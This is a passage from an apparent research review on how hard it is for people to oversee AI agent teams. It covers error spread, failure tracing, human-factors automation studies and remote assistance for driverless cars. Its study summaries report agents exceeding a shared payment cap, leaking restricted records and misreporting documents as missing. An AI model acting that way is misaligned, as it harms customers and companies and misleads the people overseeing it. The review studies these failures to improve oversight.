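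The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The infection rate β is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a round, for example because it corrects itself or checks an outside source.

Suppose the agents preparing the quarterly report form a mesh, and β is 0.37. If one colleague has the wrong revenue figure, the writer has a 37% chance of adopting it in a given round. If two colleagues have it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63², or about 60%, even if both copied the figure from the same place.

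The researchers tested six frameworks for building agent teams: two pipelines, two centralised teams and two meshes. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks every agent did, including in some teams with a reviewer. They also fitted the model to four structures:

| Structure | Infection rate β | Recovery rate δ | Agents affected at the end |
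|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.670 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.370 | 0.025 | 98.2% |
| Pipeline | 0.920 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Pipeline with sideways messages | 0.850 | 0.020 | 82.3% |

The error passes less readily along each link in the mesh than in the centralised team, but the mesh has more links, and the error affects nearly all agents in both. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue on theoretical grounds that sparse connections limit the spread of errors but also make it harder for a group to correct them. The two pipelines fit the claim about correction, since the one with extra sideways messages had a higher recovery rate and fewer affected agents.

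The model is meant to separate β, how readily agents accept a claim, from how the agents are connected. If it fully separated the two, similar agents should have a similar β in every structure, but the fitted values range from 0.370 to 0.920. The frameworks also give their agents different roles and prompts, which probably affect β too.

Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from the model, which they describe as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor. A rare error should begin to spread if βρ(A) is greater than δ. The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly influence can circulate through the graph. It is 3 for a mesh of four agents and about 1.73 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with three workers. With the fitted infection rates β, βρ(A) is 1.11 for the mesh and 1.16 for the centralised team, so the early spread would be about equally fast. In a strictly one-way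 pipeline ρ(A) is zero, so the condition is never met, even though an error can pass down the whole line.

The near-total spread also depends on how the error arrived. The researchers put the outdated notice in an agent's standing instructions, which it had little reason to doubt. In a separate test, they stated false claims plainly in ordinary messages, and few of these reached the final result, except in one pipeline framework working on logic and calculation problems, where 46.7% did. The contagion experiment therefore shows how far an error can spread once an agent accepts it, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary mistakes spread that far.

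### A coordinator can filter errors or broadcast them

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about centralised teams. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems and measured how much performance fell on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams (meshes) and 23.7% in pipelines. The order was the same with both AI models and both ways of introducing errors.

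Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top of the hierarchy, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject one that doesn't match the others. However, in the hierarchies they tested, the faulty agent was always a debater or solver, never the judge or critic above it.

Xie and colleagues tested faults that began with the coordinator and faults that began with a worker in two centralised frameworks. Coordinator faults reached the whole team in both frameworks, while worker faults had an infection rate of only 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other. The coordinator stops most of its workers' errors, but when it adopts an error, it sends it to everyone.

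Suppose a team has one coordinator and three workers, and an error is equally likely to start with any of them. If the spread rate is 100% for the coordinator's errors and 9.7% for each worker's, the average spread is (100 + 3 × 9.7) / 4, or about 32%. The coordinator starts a quarter of the errors but accounts for about 77% of the spread. A person who has time to check only one agent's work should therefore check the coordinator's.

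Huang and colleagues' ranking is less certain than the gaps suggest, because they tested only two systems of each kind, with different prompts and numbers of agents. One of the two pipelines and one of the two flat teams ran only the coding task, where faults did the most damage (22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation). Planted errors also improved some results, by up to 12.1% for a debating team on text evaluation.

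Both groups also tested defences. Huang and colleagues added an agent to inspect messages and encouraged the others to challenge what they received, which recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable systems. Xie and colleagues used a program that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. When the program fully verified uncertain claims only from influential agents, such as coordinators, 91% of runs gave a usable result without the planted error. Verifying every uncertain claim raised this to 93% but nearly doubled the computation required. When the program could detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without a defence. A human monitor who can read messages but not block them may face the same problem.

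Evidence on how errors spread supports the structure claim, but it also shows that the graph is not enough without information about how each agent treats errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an error in an agent's input survives in its output. They combined these measurements along the graph to predict the effect on the final output, for six structures that included a pipeline, a hierarchy and a mesh. Their predicted ranking of the test conditions had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. A fault in an input that all the agents shared also did more harm than one given to a single agent.

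### Failures in which every agent follows its rules

Some failures occur even when no agent is faulty. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated office workflows and ran them with ten AI models. In one workflow, five service agents deal with the same customer at different times. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit, and the company caps the customer's total at $40 a quarter. If the support agent pays $25 for a late delivery and the retention agent later pays $25 to keep the customer, each payment is within that agent's limit, but the $50 total exceeds the cap.

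The agents broke the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, and every model did so at least once. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often.

The contagion model doesn't cover this case because no false claim passes between the agents. Their payments add up in a shared ledger, and nobody is responsible for the total. A person who approves each payment separately could reasonably approve both. Lowering the agents' autonomy level would therefore add work without preventing the failure, unless the approver also sees the total. A program could check the total against the cap without a person. After Ma and colleagues' AI repair agent changed the workflow's controls, every total stayed within the cap in 20 new runs with one model.

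Ma and colleagues varied the performance pressure but kept the same team, so the 47 failures do not show that a team is worse than a single agent. A single agent handling every contact might also have neglected the payment history.

In another workflow, an agent forwards requests to a specialist agent that can read confidential records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached someone who was not authorized to see it. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to know but never did. The researchers then attached the requester's permissions to the request, and no restricted information leaked in 20 new runs. This supports the access claim, since the fix limited what the specialist could disclose and added no human approval.

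### Errors in shared records

Ma and colleagues' sales workflow shows how an error can enter through shared memory. In one run, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. An agent's meeting summary left out this limitation. The customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email to the customer described the discount as approved.

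Across all runs, 2.1% of the first meeting summaries misstated whether the company had approved the discount, but 28.7% of the database entries did. When the agents repeated the workflow, 39.6% of their new summaries were wrong. This increase is consistent with agents reading earlier mistakes back from the records, although the two groups are not identical because fewer runs produced a second summary. Later steps caught 60 of 96 hand-off errors before they reached the customer, but the final email still misstated the discount's status in 38 of 150 runs.

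Better search does not solve this problem. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a memory that records Alice's graduation year as 2015 when the source says 2012. The false entry is as relevant to a question about her graduation as the true one, so a good search will find it. When half of the stored facts were false, answer quality on three benchmarks fell to between 0.227 and 0.474 on a scale from 0 to 1. That experiment tested agent memory in general rather than teams. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that harmful content spreads more readily between agents that share a memory than between agents with separate ones.

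Labels on the entries may not help a reviewer much either. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested labels in a store that the agent itself writes to. The labels could change outcomes only if they correlated with the truth, and in this experiment they did not correlate with it. A finance officer who knows which agent entered a figure still has to check whether the figure is right.

### What the logs of failed runs contain

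Cemri and colleagues introduced the best-known classification of failures in agent teams, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate verification of the work. When three people independently labelled 15 traces, their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

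Rong He found at least one failure mode in 75.3% of the 1,642 traces in the MAST data set, which come from seven frameworks. Design problems appear in 58.1% of traces, coordination problems in 53.3% and verification problems in 55.2%. Many traces have more than one of these problems. Design and verification problems are at least as common as coordination problems, so these figures do not support structure as the main cause.

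Rong He also found that coordination failures become more common as agents make more hand-offs, but most of the evidence comes from one framework, Magentic-One, whose centralised team made a median of 17 hand-offs per run. MetaGPT, a pipeline, had a median of only 4, yet 63.2% of its traces contained a coordination failure, compared with 60.0% for Magentic-One. If one instruction in sixteen goes wrong, as Rong He estimates, four hand-offs should produce a failure in only about 22% of traces. Something other than the number of hand-offs, perhaps the prompts or the tasks, must explain the rest. Failures can also increase the number of hand-offs, because a team that has gone wrong tends to repeat itself.

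MAST covers agents that work towards a shared goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that worked for different people or companies and kept their documents private. It covers more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but none went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. This fits the near-zero recovery rates in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Some final reports described a document as missing when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. An outsider cannot tell this mistake from a deliberate lie without logs of what each agent could access. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be no single supervisor with all of those logs.

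Researchers often use AI judges to label failures, but these judges also make mistakes. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different judges can disagree about the cause of the same failure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in which an automated judge counted an agent's report of a teammate's error as the agent's own error. A team that catches more mistakes could therefore look less reliable.

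### Finding the responsible agent and step

How accurately investigators can trace an agent team's failures is a fairly direct measure of how hard the team is to oversee. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, the first data set for measuring this accuracy, from 184 failures by 127 agent teams. For each failure, experts named the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the team succeed, and the agent that made it.

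Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. That includes time spent checking one another's work, so a single investigator might be faster but less reliable. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled these cases by discussion.

AI models fell far short of matching the labels the experts had agreed on. The best method for naming the right agent succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the best for finding the exact step succeeded in 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run. On the Magentic-One logs, the best method for finding the exact step in the main test was right only 8.8% of the time, although another method came within five steps in 43.1% of cases.

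Failures were harder to trace in long logs, and for runs of 93 to 130 steps the methods almost never found the right step. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of structures, centralised teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent, so structure could make failures harder to trace simply by lengthening the log. Who&When cannot separate the effect of structure from that of length, because its longest logs all come from the same centralised team.

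Most of the AI results in Who&When come from GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. Ma and colleagues' AI auditor, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 44 planted failures in a set of 100 runs, though it had the companies' rules and documents, which made its task easier in some respects. It also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without a planted failure. Some of these problems may be real, but a person would have to check them.

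The auditor's reports were much easier to check when it had to cite specific steps in a fixed format. With that format, the citations in 80 of its 81 findings led to the right place in the log, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote freely. Giving the auditor a graph of the interactions cut the text it had to read by 21.9%, and it still found every planted failure. This is direct evidence that a map of a team's structure can reduce the work of oversight, although the auditor was an AI model rather than a person.

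Newer data sets are much larger, but their labels have problems. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its makers took successful runs, introduced one error into each and kept those that then failed, so they know where the fault began. But inserting an error can leave clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the data, an agent never recorded reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. In another data set, a simple classifier matched GPT-4.1 overall only because it did better on planted errors, while GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones. High scores on planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to how well a tool would trace a real failure.

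Some failures also have more than one reasonable explanation, as *DeFA* (2026) notes of some runs in Who&When Pro. If the collector copies the wrong revenue figure and the checker approves it, correcting either mistake would keep the wrong figure out of the report. Under Who&When's rule, the collector's mistake counts as the cause because it came first, but a company may learn more from asking why the checker missed it.

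*BLADE* (2026) tests tracing methods on a centralised team, a debating team and a pipeline, after removing information that would give away the planted errors. Its scores can't be fairly compared across structures, because a method only has to identify any turn by the right agent in the right round for the debating team, but must find the exact step for the other two.

In these tests, the investigator also knows from the start that the run failed, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out in its discussion of Who&When Pro. A supervisor usually has to discover the failure first, and *MAESTRO* found that failed runs often finish without any error message. The wrong revenue figure could sit in a finished report for months before anyone began to trace it.

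### Approval and structure in the same experiment

Almost none of these studies varies both the autonomy level and the structure. The agents generally worked without a person approving their steps, and the reviewers in the simulated offices were AI agents too. The studies therefore cannot show whether human approval stops more errors in a pipeline than in a mesh.

Xie and colleagues come closest to comparing approval with notification, in a small test that varied when a correction arrived. An early correction resembles approval before an action, and a late one resembles notification afterwards. The team had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of affected work when the error was corrected at step 2, 2.9 at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. This measure counts the affected work produced before the correction, so it rises almost automatically with delay, and it does not show how much effort the correction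 took.

A direct test of the interaction claim would be to plant the same error in a pipeline and a mesh, and run each once with human approval beforehand and once with notification afterwards.

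## Experiments with human supervisors

Experiments on agent teams rarely measure the human supervisor, but human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured pilots, control-room crews and robot operators for decades. Experiments that vary how much a machine does can test whether the burden of oversight follows autonomy level, and those that vary how many machines one person runs can test whether it follows the structure of interactions, provided that the machines affect one another.

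### Does more automation mean less work?

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it takes over a later stage or does more within a stage.

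The original experiments seldom reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment. They calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. In the table, situation awareness means the operator's understanding of what the system is doing and what state it is in.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
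|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance and less effort in normal operation, but with poorer awareness and poorer recovery from a breakdown. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder.

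The burden of oversight can therefore fall in normal running and rise when something fails. A finance officer who approves every entry spends time on it each day but always knows roughly where the accounts stand. If the agents only notify her, she has to rebuild that knowledge when something goes wrong. Suppose approval takes her 200 minutes per hundred reports, plus 10 minutes to sort out each failure, while reading notifications takes 50 minutes, plus 60 for each failure. With one failure per hundred reports, approval takes 210 minutes in total and notification takes 110. With five failures, approval takes 250 minutes and notification takes 350. Notification takes less time only if there are fewer than three failures per hundred reports.

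The workload result is weaker than the usual summary suggests. Workload fell clearly with automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. The published table gives a p-value of 0.056 for the average, but the test statistic beside it (t = −1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. Perceived workload is how hard people felt they were working, which may be less than the effort needed to catch serious errors.

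The harm to recovery seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments included this change, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, so the reported correlation of −0.90 with that performance comes from only those two. In the other seven experiments that measured it, the average correlation was about −0.17.

If the boundary is real, a user who answers an agent's approval prompts is on its more automated side. An agent that asks permission to post an entry has already chosen the entry, even though nothing happens without her consent. Onnasch and colleagues advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out at least some actions where they may have to take over. For instance, the finance officer might reconcile one account herself each month rather than approve the agents' version of all of them.

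### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Only three of those 18 experiments used experts, and most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. A computer system helped the crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked with no automation and with three increasing degrees of it, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and fault handling did not appear.

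Jamieson and Skraaning had been moving towards this view for some time. Their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) list a series of automation studies going back to 1997. In an earlier exchange, they also endorsed Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. If so, results from a student running one simple task may not apply to a control room, however many such experiments there are.

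Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer system that helped the crews did not. The meta-analysis was about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice.
- The awareness questionnaire asked operators how important various measurements were, not what the measurements currently showed. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
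- The operators' own ratings did follow the predicted pattern. They reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.
- There were only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference in how they handled the fault.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine gains with losses after a failure.

The objection about sample size is serious. With eight crews, a paired comparison would miss an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, large by the usual convention, about half the time. The awareness result is harder to dismiss on those grounds because the experiment did find a difference, in the opposite direction from the prediction. But the crews answered the questionnaire at the end of each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had happened. The fault was also similar each time, so they may have been looking for it after the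 first scenario.

The objection about the valve is less convincing for AI agents, because their supervisors have to catch both kinds of failure. The bank may send the agents a corrupted file, or the agents may misread a good one. The nuclear experiment is relevant to the corrupted file, and the meta-analysis is relevant to the misreading. More automation could plausibly help with one and hurt with the other.

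In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. They see no good reason to treat null results as uninformative, and they suspect that the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for complex work, but they note that aviation accident reports often mention these same problems. Wickens had argued earlier, in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), that the trade-off model can be refined to answer doubts about its use in design.

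Other studies of workload do not settle the matter either. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that perceived workload in a complex control environment fell as the level of automation rose, during both disruptions and normal running. This counts against the idea that workload must increase when something goes wrong, although a disruption to the traffic or the plant is different from a failure of the automation. Performance also varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies had found that drivers using it had about the same workload as people driving by hand, which makes sense if the driver still has to watch the road.

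In most of these experiments, routine effort fell or stayed the same as the system became more autonomous, so they don't support a simple rule that more autonomous systems take more work to oversee. The evidence that burden follows autonomy level comes from recovery after a breakdown, and it is stronger in the laboratory than in realistic work.

### How many robots can one person run?

Research on robot teams offers a formula for the number of robots one person can supervise, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They start from neglect time, the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is roughly how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

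One full cycle for a robot is its neglect time plus its interaction time. The person has to attend to every robot once per cycle, so the number she can run is the length of the cycle divided by the time each robot takes:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work on a report for 20 minutes before it needs the finance officer, who then spends 5 minutes checking and redirecting it. She can run 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. A more autonomous version might work for 40 minutes at a time. If she still needs only 5 minutes per visit, she can run 9. But if each visit takes 10 minutes because there is twice as much to catch up on, she can still run only 5.

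Olsen and Goodrich stress that the two times are not independent. A robot that takes orders in formal logic might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take longer than the time saved. Designers can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot, but it may then do less useful work. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise treats an operator's free time as dependent on both the robot's autonomy and the design of its interface.

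In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with a search game. Eight people at a time raced for cash prizes, each directing 18 simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots tried to work their way around it, and planning robots looked ahead and chose a route. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at once. They repeated the race with fewer obstacles, and again with a low-resolution display that forced people to scroll.

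| Robot | Original maze | Fewer obstacles | Original maze with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

In the original maze, replacing simple robots with planning ones let each person keep about 3.5 times as many robots working. This is strong evidence against a general rule that more independent machines need more supervision. But the planning robots needed less help because they were better at getting around obstacles, and nobody had to approve any robot's moves. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of removing approvals from an agent whose ability stays the same.

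The other two columns show that the same robots can need very different amounts of attention. Fewer obstacles raised the planning robots' fan-out by 78%, and scrolling lowered it by 22%. A company that measures how many agents one employee can supervise on easy invoices will therefore overestimate how many she can supervise on difficult ones.

Fan-out has two weaknesses as a measure of oversight. First, it counts the robots making progress rather than the errors the operator catches. The simulated robots never crashed, and a robot that met an obstacle it could not handle stopped where the operator could see it. By contrast, an AI agent that has copied the wrong revenue figure keeps writing, and nothing on the screen shows that its neglect time has run out.

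The second is that it hides requests that arrive together. If each of five agents needs the officer a fifth of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need her at once about 26% of the time. Staff who assist robotaxis remotely face the same problem. Letting software decide which machine a person deals with next may not help much. In two experiments with robots that needed repair, operators did worse than predicted when software directed their attention, possibly because people switch tasks more easily when they choose for themselves.

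### Robots that must coordinate

The fan-out formula assumes that leaving one robot alone does not affect the others. *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, by Sycara and Lewis, classifies robot-team tasks by how complex they are to control. Lewis distinguishes robots that act separately, such as those each searching their own area, from robots that have to coordinate, such as two pushing the same box. The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they act separately, but faster when they have to coordinate, because a command to one may require a new command to another.

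As an illustration, suppose each machine takes 3 minutes of a supervisor's time per hour, and each link she has to coordinate takes another half minute. These figures are invented, but the number of links depends on the structure of the interactions.

| Structure | Links between n machines | Minutes per hour for ten machines | Most that one person can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 30 | 20 |
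| Pipeline | n − 1 | 34.5 | 17 |
| Mesh | n(n − 1)/2 | 52.5 | 10 |

The machines are equally autonomous in all three rows, so the structure claim predicts this pattern. The pattern depends on the supervisor having to manage each link. If only a few of the 45 links in a mesh of ten machines need her attention, the mesh may be no harder to run than the pipeline.

Olsen and Wood's experiments provide some evidence on both halves of Lewis's distinction, although they were not designed to test it. Their robots acted separately, so effort per robot should have stayed constant, and it roughly did across the three types of robot in the original maze. But when the researchers slowed the bouncing robots down, which let people keep 4.44 of them going instead of 1.62, the estimated effort per intervention rose by 39%. Olsen and Wood suggest that people with more robots spend longer deciding which one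 needs help and remembering what it was doing. Total effort can therefore grow faster than the number of machines even when the machines act separately. However, Olsen and Wood calculated effort from the fan-out formula rather than measuring it directly.

Their early trials also showed that a shared resource can link machines that are meant to work separately. All the robots started in one corner of the maze, where they got in one another's way, and the operators concentrated on the few in front. Spreading the robots around the edge solved the crowding without changing the robots. The low fan-out in the corner was therefore partly due to limited space rather than the operators' limited attention. Agents waiting for access to the same ledger could cause a similar problem, which hiring a second supervisor would not fix.

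Letting the machines coordinate themselves would remove the half-minute per link in the calculation above, so one person could run twenty machines in any of the three structures. But the supervisor would know less about why each machine acted as it did. If coordination failed, she would have to work out what went wrong from messages she had never read, and a mesh has more of these than a pipeline. The meta-analysis found this combination of easier routine work and harder recovery for single machines. If it also holds for teams, a higher autonomy level would save the most routine work in the structures where failures are hardest to sort out, which is a form of the interaction claim.

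### From operators to people who supervise AI agents

None of these experiments asked people to approve the actions of AI agents built on language models, or counted how many of the agents' errors people caught. The results can still help predict where the work of supervising such agents would come from, if one puts plausible times into the fan-out formula.

Much of the burden of approval prompts may come from switching between agents. Olsen and Wood divide an intervention into four parts: noticing which robot needs help, recalling its situation, solving the problem and giving the command. Suppose an agent asks for approval after every 2 minutes of work. If the officer needs 40 seconds to recall the agent's situation and 20 seconds to judge the request, she can supervise 120/60 + 1 = 3 agents. If the agent instead presents five requests together after every 10 minutes of work, she recalls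 the situation once and judges all five in 140 seconds. She can then supervise about five agents and still review every action. This works only if the actions can wait or be undone, so the benefit depends on access as well as autonomy.

Tracing failures could take up much more of her time. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent roughly 27 minutes on each one. Suppose a team works for 30 minutes per task and the officer checks each result in 3 minutes. If nothing went wrong, she could supervise 11 teams. If one task in ten fails and takes 27 minutes to trace, her average time per task rises to 5.7 minutes and she can supervise about six. If a more complex structure doubled the tracing time, she could supervise only four or five. Reading the results would take no longer, so a company that timed only routine reviews would miss the difference.

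Ordinary users may do worse than these estimates, because people in experiments often have training and manual skills that ordinary users lack. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports that, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to have simulators for testing and retraining operators. Most people who use AI agents have never practised for a failure, and they may not be able to do the work by hand either. A bookkeeper can redo an agent's reconciliation, but someone who asks an agent for software she could not write has no manual skill to fall back on. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about industrial plants, where the first supervisors of automated systems had run the process by hand but later ones would not have that experience.

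It is hard to say how much experts differ from others. Onnasch and colleagues found that expertise did not change the trade-off, but three experiments with experts are too few to show much. The regulator, the NRC, treats the question as difficult enough to need its own research, and ran three large experiments partly to develop a method for studying control-room tasks with novices. Novices on a simplified task may be a better guide to ordinary users of agents than licensed crews are, but they do not face the consequences of their mistakes.

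Motivation also affects fan-out. Olsen and Wood paid their first participants simply for taking part. Some put in little effort, and fan-out was often low even when videos showed that people could have managed more robots. It was much higher and more uniform when participants raced for prizes. Someone who approves an agent's requests between other tasks is probably more like the first group.

Experiments also make failures unusually frequent, and many include several in one session. People tend to miss the first failure of an automated system but do better on later ones. An employee whose agents make one serious mistake a year is like a participant facing the first failure, so average detection rates from such sessions would overstate her chance of catching that mistake.

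## Field data from automated driving and automated pricing

Systems in everyday use fail at their real rate, which experiments with human supervisors rarely reproduce. Driving and pricing come close to a natural test of whether the burden of oversight follows autonomy level or interaction structure. Cars on the same public roads operate at different autonomy levels, while pricing software with roughly the same freedom to set prices has different effects depending on what competitors use. But nobody assigned the cars or the software at random, so other differences could explain some of the results.

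### Who has to watch the road

Under SAE International's levels, a level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout, a level 3 driver only has to respond to the car's alerts to take over, and nobody in a level 4 car has to do either. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, argued in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that companies offering rides in level 2 cars should tell passengers that the driver must monitor the car continuously.

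An hour of level 2 driving therefore takes an hour of one person's attention, however good the system is. A level 4 car needs help only occasionally, and one person can help many cars. Human attention per vehicle falls as the level rises, the opposite of what the level claim predicts. Access does not explain the difference, since a car at either level can kill someone.

Regulators and politicians still tend to ask for more oversight at higher levels of automation. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has stricter crash reporting rules for driverless systems and gives their higher level of automation as the reason. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that a driverless car needs more rigorous remote assistance than one with a person behind the wheel. That is plausible, since a driverless car has no driver to correct a bad instruction,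 but it concerns how good the assistance must be, not how many hours of it the cars need.

### Why crash counts cannot be compared across levels

Using less human attention is an advantage only if serious crashes stay rare. The main US source on crashes is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It separates level 2 cars from cars with an "automated driving system", which covers levels 3 to 5.

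Level 2 systems and automated driving systems have different crash-reporting rules. A level 2 crash must be reported if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, crashes that cause lesser injuries or some property damage must be reported too.

Manufacturers are also less likely to find out about level 2 crashes. Most of these cars are privately owned, and NHTSA warns that many record little crash data and that the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. Operators of driverless fleets can generally report promptly and in detail. NHTSA also does not adjust the crash counts for the number of cars on the road or the miles they drive.

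An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose level 2 cars drive 10 billion miles and produce 1,000 crash reports, while level 4 cars drive 100 million miles and produce 500. Level 2 has twice as many reports, but level 4 has 50 times as many per mile. Suppose also that nine in ten of the level 4 reports describe minor crashes that a level 2 manufacturer would not have to report, and that manufacturers never learn of half the serious level 2 crashes. After correcting for both, level 4's crash rate per mile is only 2.5 times that of level 2.

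Counts from different years are also hard to compare. According to a May 2026 notice, NHTSA has dropped a rule that often required several companies to report the same crash, so older totals may contain more duplicates.

NHTSA's crash reports alone cannot show whether level 2 or level 4 is safer. In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require standard reports of miles driven and to align its crash data more closely with other crash databases. IIHS based these recommendations on its forthcoming comparison of level 4 vehicles with human drivers. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a raw count of incidents depends on how dangerous a system is, how much people use it and how likely anyone is to report a failure. For automated cars, they could adjust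 for use because California publishes the miles that companies drive autonomously.

### The safety record of driverless fleets

The best figures for a driverless fleet come from Waymo. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reported that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and 88% fewer in San Francisco. By August it claimed 16 times fewer serious crashes than human drivers, or about 94% fewer, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* (2026).

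Comparing drivers in the same areas removes one obvious bias, since city streets and rural highways have different risks. But the comparison group is human drivers in general rather than people supervising a level 2 system, so the comparison does not measure how safety changes between levels 2 and 4. The result also reflects Waymo's whole operation, including its testing, remote staff and decisions about when to suspend service. It suggests that Waymo can operate without a driver in each car and still have fewer serious crashes than ordinary drivers.

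### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to the next available assistant, who usually answers within seconds. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. Assistants do not watch the cars, and a car keeps driving itself and can reject their advice. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers.

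Counting cars exaggerates the workload because some are always parked or charging, so miles are a better measure. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour of assistance. A level 2 driver averaging 20 miles per hour covers 20 miles for each hour of attention. By this measure, the driverless fleet needs about a seventeenth as much human attention per mile.

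The true reduction in work is smaller, because some of it has moved to other Waymo employees, who talk to passengers, manage incidents day and night, retrieve stuck cars and test new software. But even if five times as many people were on duty, the fleet would cover 68 miles for each hour they worked, more than three times as many as the level 2 driver covers.

This is good evidence that a higher autonomy level doesn't always mean more human work. But as with Olsen and Wood's planning robots, the cars need less help largely because they are more capable. Removing the driver from a level 2 car would also save attention, but would presumably raise the crash rate.

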